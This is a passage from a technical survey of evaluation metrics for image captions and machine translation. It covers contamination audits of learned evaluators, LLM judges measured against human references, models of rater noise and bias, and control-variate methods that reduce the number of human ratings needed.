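Detection AUC no longer separates the better metrics. Among metrics that do more than count word overlap, it ranges from 0.96 to 0.97 on Polaris, while τ_A ranges from 0.20 to 0.33. Detection is also easy. Comparing a caption's CLIP text embedding with that of its closest reference, without using the image, gives an AUC of 0.98 for captions whose only rating is the lowest.

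Measuring the two abilities separately can reverse a ranking. On all three recent test sets, CLIPScore has a higher tau than single-word BLEU across all samples, but a lower tau when samples with the lowest score are excluded. CLIPScore measures whether a caption matches its image, so it does little to distinguish between captions that all match. BLEU compares a caption's wording with the references, and a version of CLIPScore that also uses references closes most or all of the gap.

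### Five rules and a new ranking

Zhang and colleagues propose five rules for testing learned evaluators:

1. Rank an evaluator on a test set only if its training data contain none of that set's samples. Otherwise, retrain it without them or leave it unranked.
2. Report tau both for all samples and for those above the lowest score. Where captions have several ratings, also report how often the metric picks the better of two captions for the same image.
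3. Compare metrics on the same random draws of images, correct for the number of comparisons, and state which metrics are statistically level with the first.
4. Train an evaluator at least three times and state the rule for choosing the saved version.
5. Show how well human ratings do on the same samples, without treating this as an upper limit.

The audit then ranked 33 metrics. The simplest learned one was the ridge regression on SigLIP features. The audit also tested three zero-shot judges, which are open models that take images and text as input and are not trained on ratings. Each judge rates a caption from 0 to 9, and the caption's score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This avoids the many ties that whole-number ratings would produce.

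*RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge fine-tuned on human ratings. An ordinary language model chooses its next token from about 100,000, but a rating needs only five options, so Koyama and colleagues first trained a small output layer to reproduce the model's own probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5. They then froze this layer and fine-tuned the model on human ratings from Spica and a new collection of rated video captions. Most of the benefit for image captions seems to come from the ratings, since fine-tuning with the ordinary output layer reached 59.0 on Flickr8k-Expert, against 59.5 for the full method.

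The table gives tau for all samples, in points. For Rigel, it shows the better of the results with and without references.

| Evaluator | Polaris | Spica | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge (InternVL, with references) | 60.5 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Ridge regression, trained on Polaris | 59.5 | 61.8 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Polos | 58.9 | 60.6 | 52.6 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
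| DENEB | 58.3 | 61.5 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| Pearl | 57.6 | 61.0 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Rigel | unranked | unranked | unranked | 59.9 | 66.3 |

On the recent test sets, the three zero-shot judges with references ranked in the top three. On Polaris and Spica, they were statistically tied with one another and ahead of all other metrics, while on the smaller Nebula set, seven metrics were statistically tied for first. Judges can catch errors that other metrics miss. For example, one Polaris caption mentions two women, but the photograph shows a woman and a man. Polos-style evaluators and embedding metrics scored the caption high, while the judge scored it low, as people had. Judges make other mistakes, such as underrating a correct caption because of a misspelt word.

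Duplicates in the training data can greatly affect a metric's rank. Pearl scored 61.3 on Polaris when trained on the released Spica data, and would have been ahead of every ranked metric in 99.8% of the random draws. It came twelfth when trained without the duplicates. Memorisation does not explain the whole drop, since removing the duplicates also lowered Pearl's score by about a point on samples with no duplicates.

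The ridge regression scored 0.3 to 2.1 points higher than Polos, DENEB and Pearl on the recent test sets. Across all six benchmarks, it was significantly better in 8 of 18 comparisons and significantly worse in one, against Pearl on Composite. It probably did well partly because its inputs already include the differences and products of the embeddings. Polos lost 18 points on Composite when Wada and colleagues removed these features.

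The regression had an advantage because it used SigLIP, which is newer than the CLIP model in Polos. When it used the same CLIP features and ratings as Polos, the two did not differ significantly on the recent sets. The network in Polos therefore adds little on those sets, and changing the encoder from CLIP to SigLIP adds 1.2 to 1.9 points.

The regression's lead over Pearl also depends on which ratings it was trained on. The version in the table was trained on Polaris. Another version, trained on Spica as Pearl was, scored 0.4 to 0.8 points below Pearl on the same three test sets. On Composite, the Spica version scored higher than the Polaris version (62.1 against 59.4), so neither collection gives better results on every test set. A simple regression can compete with these networks, but the results don't show that Pearl's design is useless.

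Rigel came first on all three older benchmarks. Its strength is probably detecting poor captions. On Flickr8k-Expert, where 58% of samples have the lowest score, several zero-shot judges were among the best at ranking the better captions but had only middling results overall. On the recent sets, Rigel's best result was slightly above the leading judge's, but the first rule excludes that result because Rigel's only public version was trained on the released Spica data. Composite required a small exception to the same rule because one of its 11,982 samples is in Spica's training set.

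### Small differences between large test sets

Many of the differences in the table are too small to trust. To test a pair of metrics, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew images at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculated the difference between the two metrics each time. Comparing both metrics on the same draws removes variation that affects both, such as a draw with many easy images.

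Among the eight best metrics on each test set, 12 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on Polaris, 10 on Spica and only one on Nebula. Of the nine comparisons between Polos, DENEB and Pearl on these sets, one was significant, and the order of the three metrics changed from set to set. On the older benchmarks, eight of nine comparisons were significant, and the order was always Pearl, DENEB, Polos.

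The recent sets contain many easy captions and repeated ratings of the same captions, which add to their size but give little information about the best metrics. They also contain very little evidence about which of two captions for the same image is better. Polaris has 539 usable pairs of this kind and Spica has 308, too few to separate any of the leading metrics, while Flickr8k-Expert has 14,605.

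### Judges above the human reference

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well people's ratings predict one another, as a human reference. For each rating of a caption, they used the average of that caption's other ratings as the prediction, then computed tau between predictions and ratings as for any metric. They included only samples above the lowest score.

| Test set | Human reference | Best zero-shot judge |
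|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 31.1 | 33.5 |
| Spica | 30.2 | 33.9 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 52.5 | 52.7 |

The judge was significantly ahead on Polaris and Spica, as were the other two judges with references. None of the three judges had learned from these ratings. On Polaris, 22 of 31 metrics were significantly below the reference, and on Spica, 19 of 30 were.

A judge can score above the human reference because that reference includes the noise of a small group of raters. Such a score does not mean that the judge understands captions better than people do. Suppose that, over a very large number of raters, one caption would average 3.2 and another 3.6. With only a few ratings of each, the first may have the higher average, and the human prediction then puts the two in the wrong order. A judge whose scores follow the long-run averages puts them in the right order and will agree with a further rating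 more often. The supposed human ceiling for SAJA's summary scores had a similar weakness.

The result also depends on the setup of the comparison. Hirano and colleagues asked four people to score 330 Nebula captions and compared each person's scores with the average ratings in the collection. The mean tau was 63.3, above the 58.4 that Pearl reached on the whole test set. This comparison included the captions with the lowest score and used averages as the target.

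### Which published results are affected

The audit gives no reason to doubt the main results of the four papers that introduced Polos, DENEB, Pearl and Rigel. Each evaluator's training data contain at most 0.1% of any test set on which its own paper reports results. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the papers' figures to within half a point, except on Composite, where their retrained DENEB and Pearl scored higher than the papers had reported.

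Duplicates can still affect the baselines. The papers on DENEB, Pearl and Rigel all test Polos on Nebula, although Polos's training set contains 24.4% of that test set. When the Polos network was retrained for the audit, the duplicates raised its Nebula result by 1.7 points. An inflated baseline would make the newer evaluators' lead look too small. Matsuda and colleagues reported 54.1 for DENEB and 53.9 for Polos, while the audit's versions trained without duplicates reached 54.0 and 52.6. However, a separate check found no significant inflation in the published Polos model.

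Evaluators trained on several collections at once are at greater risk of having test ratings in their training data. For *EXPERT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a judge on Polaris and Nebula together. They noticed that the two collections share captions, merged the copies, and tested on the official test splits "to ensure no overlap with the training data". But one collection's training set overlaps with the other's test set. EXPERT's released training files contain 50.2% of the Polaris test samples and 24.4% of the Nebula ones.

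EXPERT's lead over the next-best reference-free metric was 2.8 points on Polaris and 3.2 on Nebula, compared with 0.3 to 1.5 on Composite and the two Flickr8k sets. Memorisation could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary training on similar captions and raters. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) also trains a small evaluator, of the same name, on Polaris and Nebula and reports results on both test sets. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain either evaluator and do not claim that either one's results are inflated.

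Rigel's training code is not public, so it could not be retrained. An indirect comparison with a zero-shot judge found no inflation, but the same method recovered only about half of Pearl's known gain, so it could miss inflation of a few points. The developers of the zero-shot judges do not document which images they used for pretraining. The pretraining data may include the test photographs and their references, though it is much less likely to include human ratings of the candidates. The judges are also sensitive to small technical choices. Reading the InternVL judge's rating in a slightly different way changed its tau on Flickr8k-Expert by up to 3 points, more than the gap between most neighbouring metrics.

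## Raters as a source of error: fitting one annotator, and correcting with fresh ratings

An evaluator's correlation with human ratings only measures its agreement with the people who gave those ratings, even when no test ratings are in the training data. Those people's mistakes make the evaluator look worse than it is, but if they also rated the training texts, it can look better than it is because it has learned their preferences.

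### A model of one rating

A simple model splits the rating that rater r gives to text i into three parts:

x_ir = q_i + b_r + e_ir

Here q_i is the quality of the text, defined as the average rating it would get from a very large pool of raters. The rater's severity b_r is the same for every text, and e_ir is random noise.

The MQM scores that Freitag and colleagues collected for the 2020 competition showed that even professional raters differ in severity. Some of the variation arose because the raters worked on partly different documents. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Saldías, Foster and colleagues, 2022) removed that problem by predicting each rater's average score from those of the two other raters who had scored the same segments. The predictions were off by about 0.3 points for German and 0.8 for Chinese. A rater's own scores on less than a tenth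 of the segments predicted that rater's average better than the other two raters' scores on all of them.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) provides evidence about random noise. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues gave professional translators texts with errors already marked and asked them to correct the marks, without saying who had made them. The translators left 81% to 83% of their own marks from an earlier round unchanged, but added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. They left only 62% to 67% of a colleague's marks unchanged. Raters therefore overlook many errors they would accept if shown them, and they also disagree about what counts as an error.

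Raters also disagree in ways that differences in overall severity don't explain. One Chinese–English rater in the 2020 data gave almost twice the average penalty for fluency errors but slightly less than the average for accuracy errors. Another gave little more than half the average penalty for fluency errors. The model can account for this by adding a term h_ir for taste, the part of a rating that rater r would repeat for this text but most other raters would not share.

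### Noise lowers the measured correlation

Suppose first that taste plays no part and that severity has been removed by standardizing. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from quality:

R = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

In this model, R is also the correlation between two raters who score the same texts. Let f be an evaluator's score. Since the noise is independent of f, the covariance of f with the rating equals its covariance with quality. The rating's standard deviation, however, is larger than that of quality by a factor of 1/√R. Therefore

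corr(f, x) = corr(f, q) · √R

An evaluator with a true correlation of 0.8 appears to have only 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57 if the reliability is 0.5. Averaging k raters reduces the noise variance to σ_e²/k and raises the reliability to

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With four raters, this gives 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, and the same evaluator's correlation appears to be 0.8 × √0.8 = 0.72.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, three people and five LLM judges scored the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On a rubric with checkable requirements, the judges' average correlation was 0.418 with single raters and 0.519 with the mean of all three. The formula predicts exactly this rise from the correlation between raters, which was 0.474. This match does not confirm the noise model, because the correlation with an average follows algebraically from the pairwise correlations, whatever makes the raters agree, as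 long as their scores have similar spreads.

The assumption matters for estimating the correlation with quality itself. Dividing 0.418 by √0.474 gives 0.61, which is the correlation with quality only if quality is all the raters share. If they also share a bias, 0.61 is the correlation with quality and bias combined. For two more subjective rubrics, language and hallucinations, the same calculation gives only 0.35 and 0.40, so noise in the ratings cannot account for most of the judges' disagreement with people on them.

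Noise also makes comparisons between judges and people misleading, as with the human reference for image captions. On the checkable rubric, the held-out rater scored higher than the judge, at about 0.55 against 0.49, when both were compared with the mean of the same two people. The judge seems better when its 0.519 with the three-person mean is compared with a person's 0.474 with one colleague.

Like a metric's correlation, reliability is lower when the texts differ little in quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a constant 4.72% error rate on yes-or-no verdicts. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how widely the texts varied. A reliability value measured on one test set should therefore not be used to correct correlations on another.

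### Shared habits raise it

Taste has the opposite effect from noise if the same rater supplies both the training and test ratings. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and taste and noise each have a variance of 0.5. One evaluator predicts quality perfectly, and another predicts quality plus that rater's taste.

| Evaluator predicts | Correlation with the first rater | Correlation with a new rater |
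|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Quality and the first rater's taste | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The second evaluator predicts the first rater's held-out ratings better than the first evaluator does, but is less accurate for anyone whose taste is unrelated to that rater's. The correlation between the two raters is 0.5 here, so an evaluator that has learned nothing specific to the first rater cannot have a correlation above √0.5, or about 0.71, with that rater's ratings. A higher correlation shows that the evaluator has learned something specific to that rater.

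Pooling the ratings of many people reduces this problem, because individual tastes partly cancel. A preference that the whole pool shares does not cancel.

### Specialist AutoMQM and the examples of one rater

Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, deliberately fitted an evaluator to a particular test set. Developers often test new translation systems on the same few sets, for which people have already rated translations by older systems. The evaluator, Specialist AutoMQM, is an LLM judge that marks errors in a new translation. Its prompt contains the older translations of the same sentence and the errors that one rater marked in them. Most of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, without fine-tuning.

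To test the method, Finkelstein and colleagues left out one system at a time and compared the judge's marks on its translations with the rater's. They calculated F1 over the characters in marked errors, giving half credit when the location was right but the severity was wrong. The table gives F1 in per cent for the 2023 and 2024 WMT test sets.

| Evaluator | Examples in the prompt | 2023 | 2024 |
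|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | none | 33.5 | 16.2 |
| LLM judge | various sentences and raters | 34.7 | 24.5 |
| LLM judge | one other sentence, same rater | 27.1 | 20.0 |
| Specialist AutoMQM | same sentence, same rater | 51.6 | 35.6 |

Specialist AutoMQM improved on XCOMET by 54% in 2023 and 119% in 2024. Examples by the same rater did not help if they were for a different sentence. To test whether matching the sentence was enough without matching the rater, the researchers used a further set of ratings of the 2023 translations, each made by a different person from the first. The next table shows how well various sets of marks agreed with the original rater's.

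| Source of the marks | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the original rater's examples | 45.7 | 57.5 |
| Judge with another rater's examples | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| Judge with various sentences and raters | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Another professional | 34.9–38.5 | 38.7–39.2 |
| Program that copies marks from the examples | 27.6 | 36.5 |

When the examples covered the same sentence but came from another rater, the judge did no better than with mixed examples, so the gain depends on matching both the sentence and the rater. With the original rater's examples, the judge also agreed with that rater much more closely than other professionals did, as would be expected if it had learned the rater's habits.

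A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Eight raters had each marked the same 270 Chinese–English translations, so Finkelstein and colleagues could take the judge's examples from one rater and test it against the marks of any rater, including the same one. The judge agreed most with the test rater when that person had also supplied the examples. When the examples came from someone else, it agreed with the test rater about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

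The copying program marks any phrase in the new translation that the rater marked in an older one. Its low scores show that the judge also finds new errors and leaves out old marks that do not apply. Still, for Chinese to English, the program beat XCOMET (34.3), which had no access to this rater's marks. The comparison with XCOMET therefore does not show that Specialist AutoMQM would find more errors in new sentences. It does show that the method can predict how a known rater would mark a new system's translations of an old test set. Ratings of three older systems were enough for it to beat XCOMET. Finkelstein and colleagues argue that imitating one good rater is often more useful than imitating several noisy ones.

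Finkelstein and colleagues also combined two other raters' marks in the examples. F1 hardly changed, but recall, the share of the original rater's errors that the judge found, rose from 31% to 37% for German and from 41% to 54% for Chinese. Precision, the share of the judge's marks that the original rater shared, fell from 31% to 27% for German and from 37% to 30% for Chinese. They think the fall in precision probably reflects errors that the original rater missed rather than worse marks by the judge. This is plausible, because Riley and colleagues' translators marked many more errors when they revised their own earlier marks. But the examples now contained two people's personal preferences, which would also lead the judge to mark more text that a third person finds acceptable. Someone would have to check the extra marks to tell the two explanations apart.

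### A parameter for each rater

Specialist AutoMQM works only where the chosen rater has already marked the sentence. Another approach is to represent the differences between raters in the model itself. Finkelstein and colleagues cite several studies that model multiple raters, the earliest by Geva and colleagues in 2019. A simple version of such a model is

predicted rating = f(x) + b_r + u_r · z(x)

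where f(x) is common to all raters, b_r is severity, and z(x) holds properties of the text on which tastes may differ, such as how literal a translation is. The weights u_r describe how far rater r departs from the average in valuing them. If b_r and u_r average zero over the raters, f(x) alone predicts the average rating of a new text. Keeping the other two terms predicts one person's rating.

Training can separate these terms only if the raters' work overlaps. If rater A gives one batch an average of 3 and rater B gives a different batch an average of 4, A may be harsher or may have rated worse texts. The 2020 MQM data avoid this ambiguity because every pair of raters had documents in common. Three of the six raters marked each document, and Freitag and colleagues rotated the work through all 20 possible groups of three. Even then, the model can only measure each rater relative to the others,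 so a habit common to all six would become part of f(x) and be mistaken for quality.

### Correcting a sample of ratings with metric scores

The evaluators described so far replace human raters on new texts. A different approach keeps people in the process and uses the evaluator to make a small number of fresh ratings go further. Suppose a team wants the average human rating of a large set of translations but can only pay for n ratings. It draws n translations at random, has them rated, and runs an evaluator on the whole set. The estimate is

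estimate = ȳ − λ(f̄_sample − f̄_all)

where ȳ is the average of the n ratings, f̄_sample is the evaluator's average score on the rated translations, and f̄_all is its average on all of them. Statisticians call f a control variate. If the sample happens to contain unusually good translations, the evaluator's average will probably be too high as well, and the formula corrects for that.

For example, if raters score 100 of 10,000 translations, their average rating might be 72. The evaluator's average score is 0.80 for those 100 and 0.77 for the whole set. If a 0.1 increase in the evaluator's score goes with a 5-point increase in the rating, λ is 50, and the estimated average rating for the whole set is 72 − 50 × (0.80 − 0.77) = 70.5.

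The evaluator can be badly biased without biasing the estimate. If it scores every text 0.2 too high, its averages over the random sample and the whole set both rise by 0.2, so the difference between them stays the same. More generally, a random sample has the same expected evaluator score as the whole set, so the correction averages zero for any fixed λ.

The choice of λ affects only the variance. When the whole set is much larger than the sample, f̄_all is practically constant, and the variance of the estimate is

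(σ_y² − 2λ · cov(y, f) + λ²σ_f²) / n

This is smallest when λ = cov(y, f)/σ_f², the slope of a regression of the ratings on the evaluator's scores. Substituting that value gives

σ_y²(1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the ratings. The variance falls by a share of ρ², so the team could reach the original precision with that share fewer ratings. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of them, and one of 0.6 saves 36%. With L rated and U unrated texts, the reduction is ρ² · U/(L + U), slightly less than the full amount.

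Noise in the ratings limits the saving, because ρ is the evaluator's correlation with the ratings, not with quality. An evaluator whose correlation with quality is 0.8 would save 64% if the ratings had no noise, but only 32% if their reliability were 0.5. At that reliability, even a perfect predictor of quality would save only half, because people would still have to supply enough ratings to average out their own noise.

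### Estimating one rater's average

Saldías and colleagues tested this method, which Chaganty and colleagues had introduced to text evaluation in 2018. They used the 2020 MQM scores and ran 54 simulations for each of two language pairs, one for every combination of rater and system. Each simulation estimated one rater's average score across all of a system's segments (about 700 for German and 1,000 for Chinese) from 5% to 50% of those scores.

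The ten metrics used were those that correlated best with the ratings, but their correlations were only 0.28 to 0.41 for German and 0.43 to 0.47 for Chinese. For Chinese to English, translation length alone had a correlation of 0.44, because longer segments have room for more errors. A word count would therefore have saved almost as many ratings as the best metrics.

The table gives the average error of the estimate in MQM points.

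| Method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 0.171 | 0.290 |
| Corrected with BLEURT | 0.158 | 0.260 |
| Corrected with ten combined metrics | 0.158 | 0.246 |
| Ten combined metrics and sampling by document | 0.147 | 0.224 |

BLEURT had correlations of 0.41 and 0.46. According to the formula, these should reduce the error by 9% and 11%, and the actual reductions were 8% and 10%. The third row uses a small combined metric that Saldías and colleagues fitted to each sample. It predicts a segment's score from the 25 rated segments with the most similar metric scores. It improved on BLEURT alone for Chinese but not for German.

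Sampling by document means drawing from every document in proportion to its length, so that no difficult document is missed or overrepresented. It uses different information from the metric correction, and the two together reduced the error by 14% and 23%. On new data from 2021, the reductions were 7% for German and Russian and 21% for Chinese. Sampling more heavily from documents whose metric scores varied most gave worse estimates than plain random sampling.

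The errors vary so much from sample to sample that any single corrected estimate may be worse than the uncorrected one. Saldías and colleagues also could not find a useful guarantee on the size of the error. They therefore recommend using the method to get a better estimate from a fixed budget, not to decide when it is safe to stop rating.

### Comparing two systems

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use the same idea to compare two translation systems. In their method, prediction-powered evaluation, y is the difference between the human ratings of the two systems' translations of the same sentence, and f is the difference between the translations' metric scores. The saving is again the squared correlation between y and f. They rank metrics by this saving, averaged over all pairs of systems.

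| Ratings | Best metric | Ratings saved | Saved with chrF | Saved with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | MetricX | 15.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2022 English–Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 2022 Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2023 English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 2023 Japanese–English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| 2024 Czech–Ukrainian | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

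So the best metrics save roughly 10% to 20% of the ratings, and BLEU saves almost none. Combining metrics did not help on the Czech–Ukrainian ratings, the only ones for which the results table includes MetaMetrics. MetaMetrics would save 10.4% of those ratings, less than MetricX-24, COMET-22 or BLEURT alone.

A metric's success at ranking systems is a poor guide to how much it would save. On the Japanese–English ratings, the metric XLsim had a correlation of 0.987 with the systems' average ratings, as high as any metric's, but would save only 5.6%. COMET had a lower correlation, 0.967, but would save 9.6%. The saving depends on how well a metric predicts differences on single sentences, where most of the noise is.

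The correction can be useful even when it saves few human ratings, because a metric alone may give a precise but wrong estimate. Gao and colleagues drew repeated samples from the data and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems. Intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human ratings alone.

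Small samples need care because the same few ratings determine both λ and the uncertainty of the result. In simulations with 20 rated texts and no real difference between the two systems, the standard test gave false positives in up to 12% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. It randomly swaps the two systems' labels on individual texts and checks how often this produces a difference as large as the observed one.

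Using the same sentences for both systems usually matters more than the choice of metric. In the human ratings, using different sentences for each system increased the variance by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. Freitag and colleagues add that the same person should rate both translations where possible. The rater's severity then cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

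### Savings that depend on known error rates

Trusting the metric more can save more ratings. von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, consider a metric that declares each text adequate or inadequate. If it recognises a share s of the adequate texts and a share t of the inadequate ones, and calls a share m of all texts adequate, the true share of adequate texts is

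(m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

If s and t are both 0.7 and a metric accepts 54% of the texts, the implied true share is 0.24/0.4, or 60%. This method can detect a difference of two percentage points between systems with 2,500 human ratings and 10,000 automatic ones, whereas using human ratings alone would require 5,000.

The metric therefore saves half of the human ratings, even though it is right only 70% of the time. If half the texts are adequate, such a metric has a correlation of 0.4 with the human verdicts, and as a control variate it would save at most 16%. The extra saving depends on the assumption that s and t are known and are the same for every system. If the metric is more lenient with one system's style, the comparison is biased, and adding automatic ratings makes the result more precise without removing the bias. Control variates don't need this assumption because they use fresh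 human ratings of the systems being compared.

### Errors that fresh ratings do not remove

None of these methods corrects the raters. Gao and colleagues leave disagreement between them out of the model, and Saldías and colleagues avoid it by trying to predict only one person's average. If m raters share n ratings equally, the variance of the estimated average is approximately

σ_b²/m + σ²(1 − ρ²)/n

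where σ_b is the standard deviation of severity between raters and σ that of one rater's scores. A better metric or more texts can reduce the second term, but only more raters can reduce the first.

The first term can easily be larger. The averages of the six English–German raters have a standard deviation of about 0.3 error points, part of which comes from their rating different documents. In the same data, metrics and document sampling together reduced the error by 0.024, from 0.171 to 0.147. Hiring a second rater may therefore reduce the error in an absolute score more than any improvement in the metric would.

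When the same people rate two systems, their severity cancels out of the comparison, but their taste does not. A control-variate correction would narrow the confidence interval, but it would not change the result from the crowd workers who ranked a free human translation below two machine systems.

Errors that raters overlook are easier to deal with. Riley and colleagues found that separate groups of raters agreed more on which of two translations was better when the ratings came from a second pass over existing marks. Agreement rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.57 for Chinese and from 0.57 to as much as 0.66 for German. Starting from an automatic system's marks also improved the ratings in nearly every comparison and took slightly less time than starting from nothing.

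However, raters do not always reject wrong marks. When Riley and colleagues planted false errors, raters left 13% of them unchanged for Chinese and 25% for German, and one person kept 79%. If the first marks come from the evaluator that the fresh ratings are meant to correct, some of its mistakes will end up in those ratings. The raters should start from unmarked text or from another source's marks.
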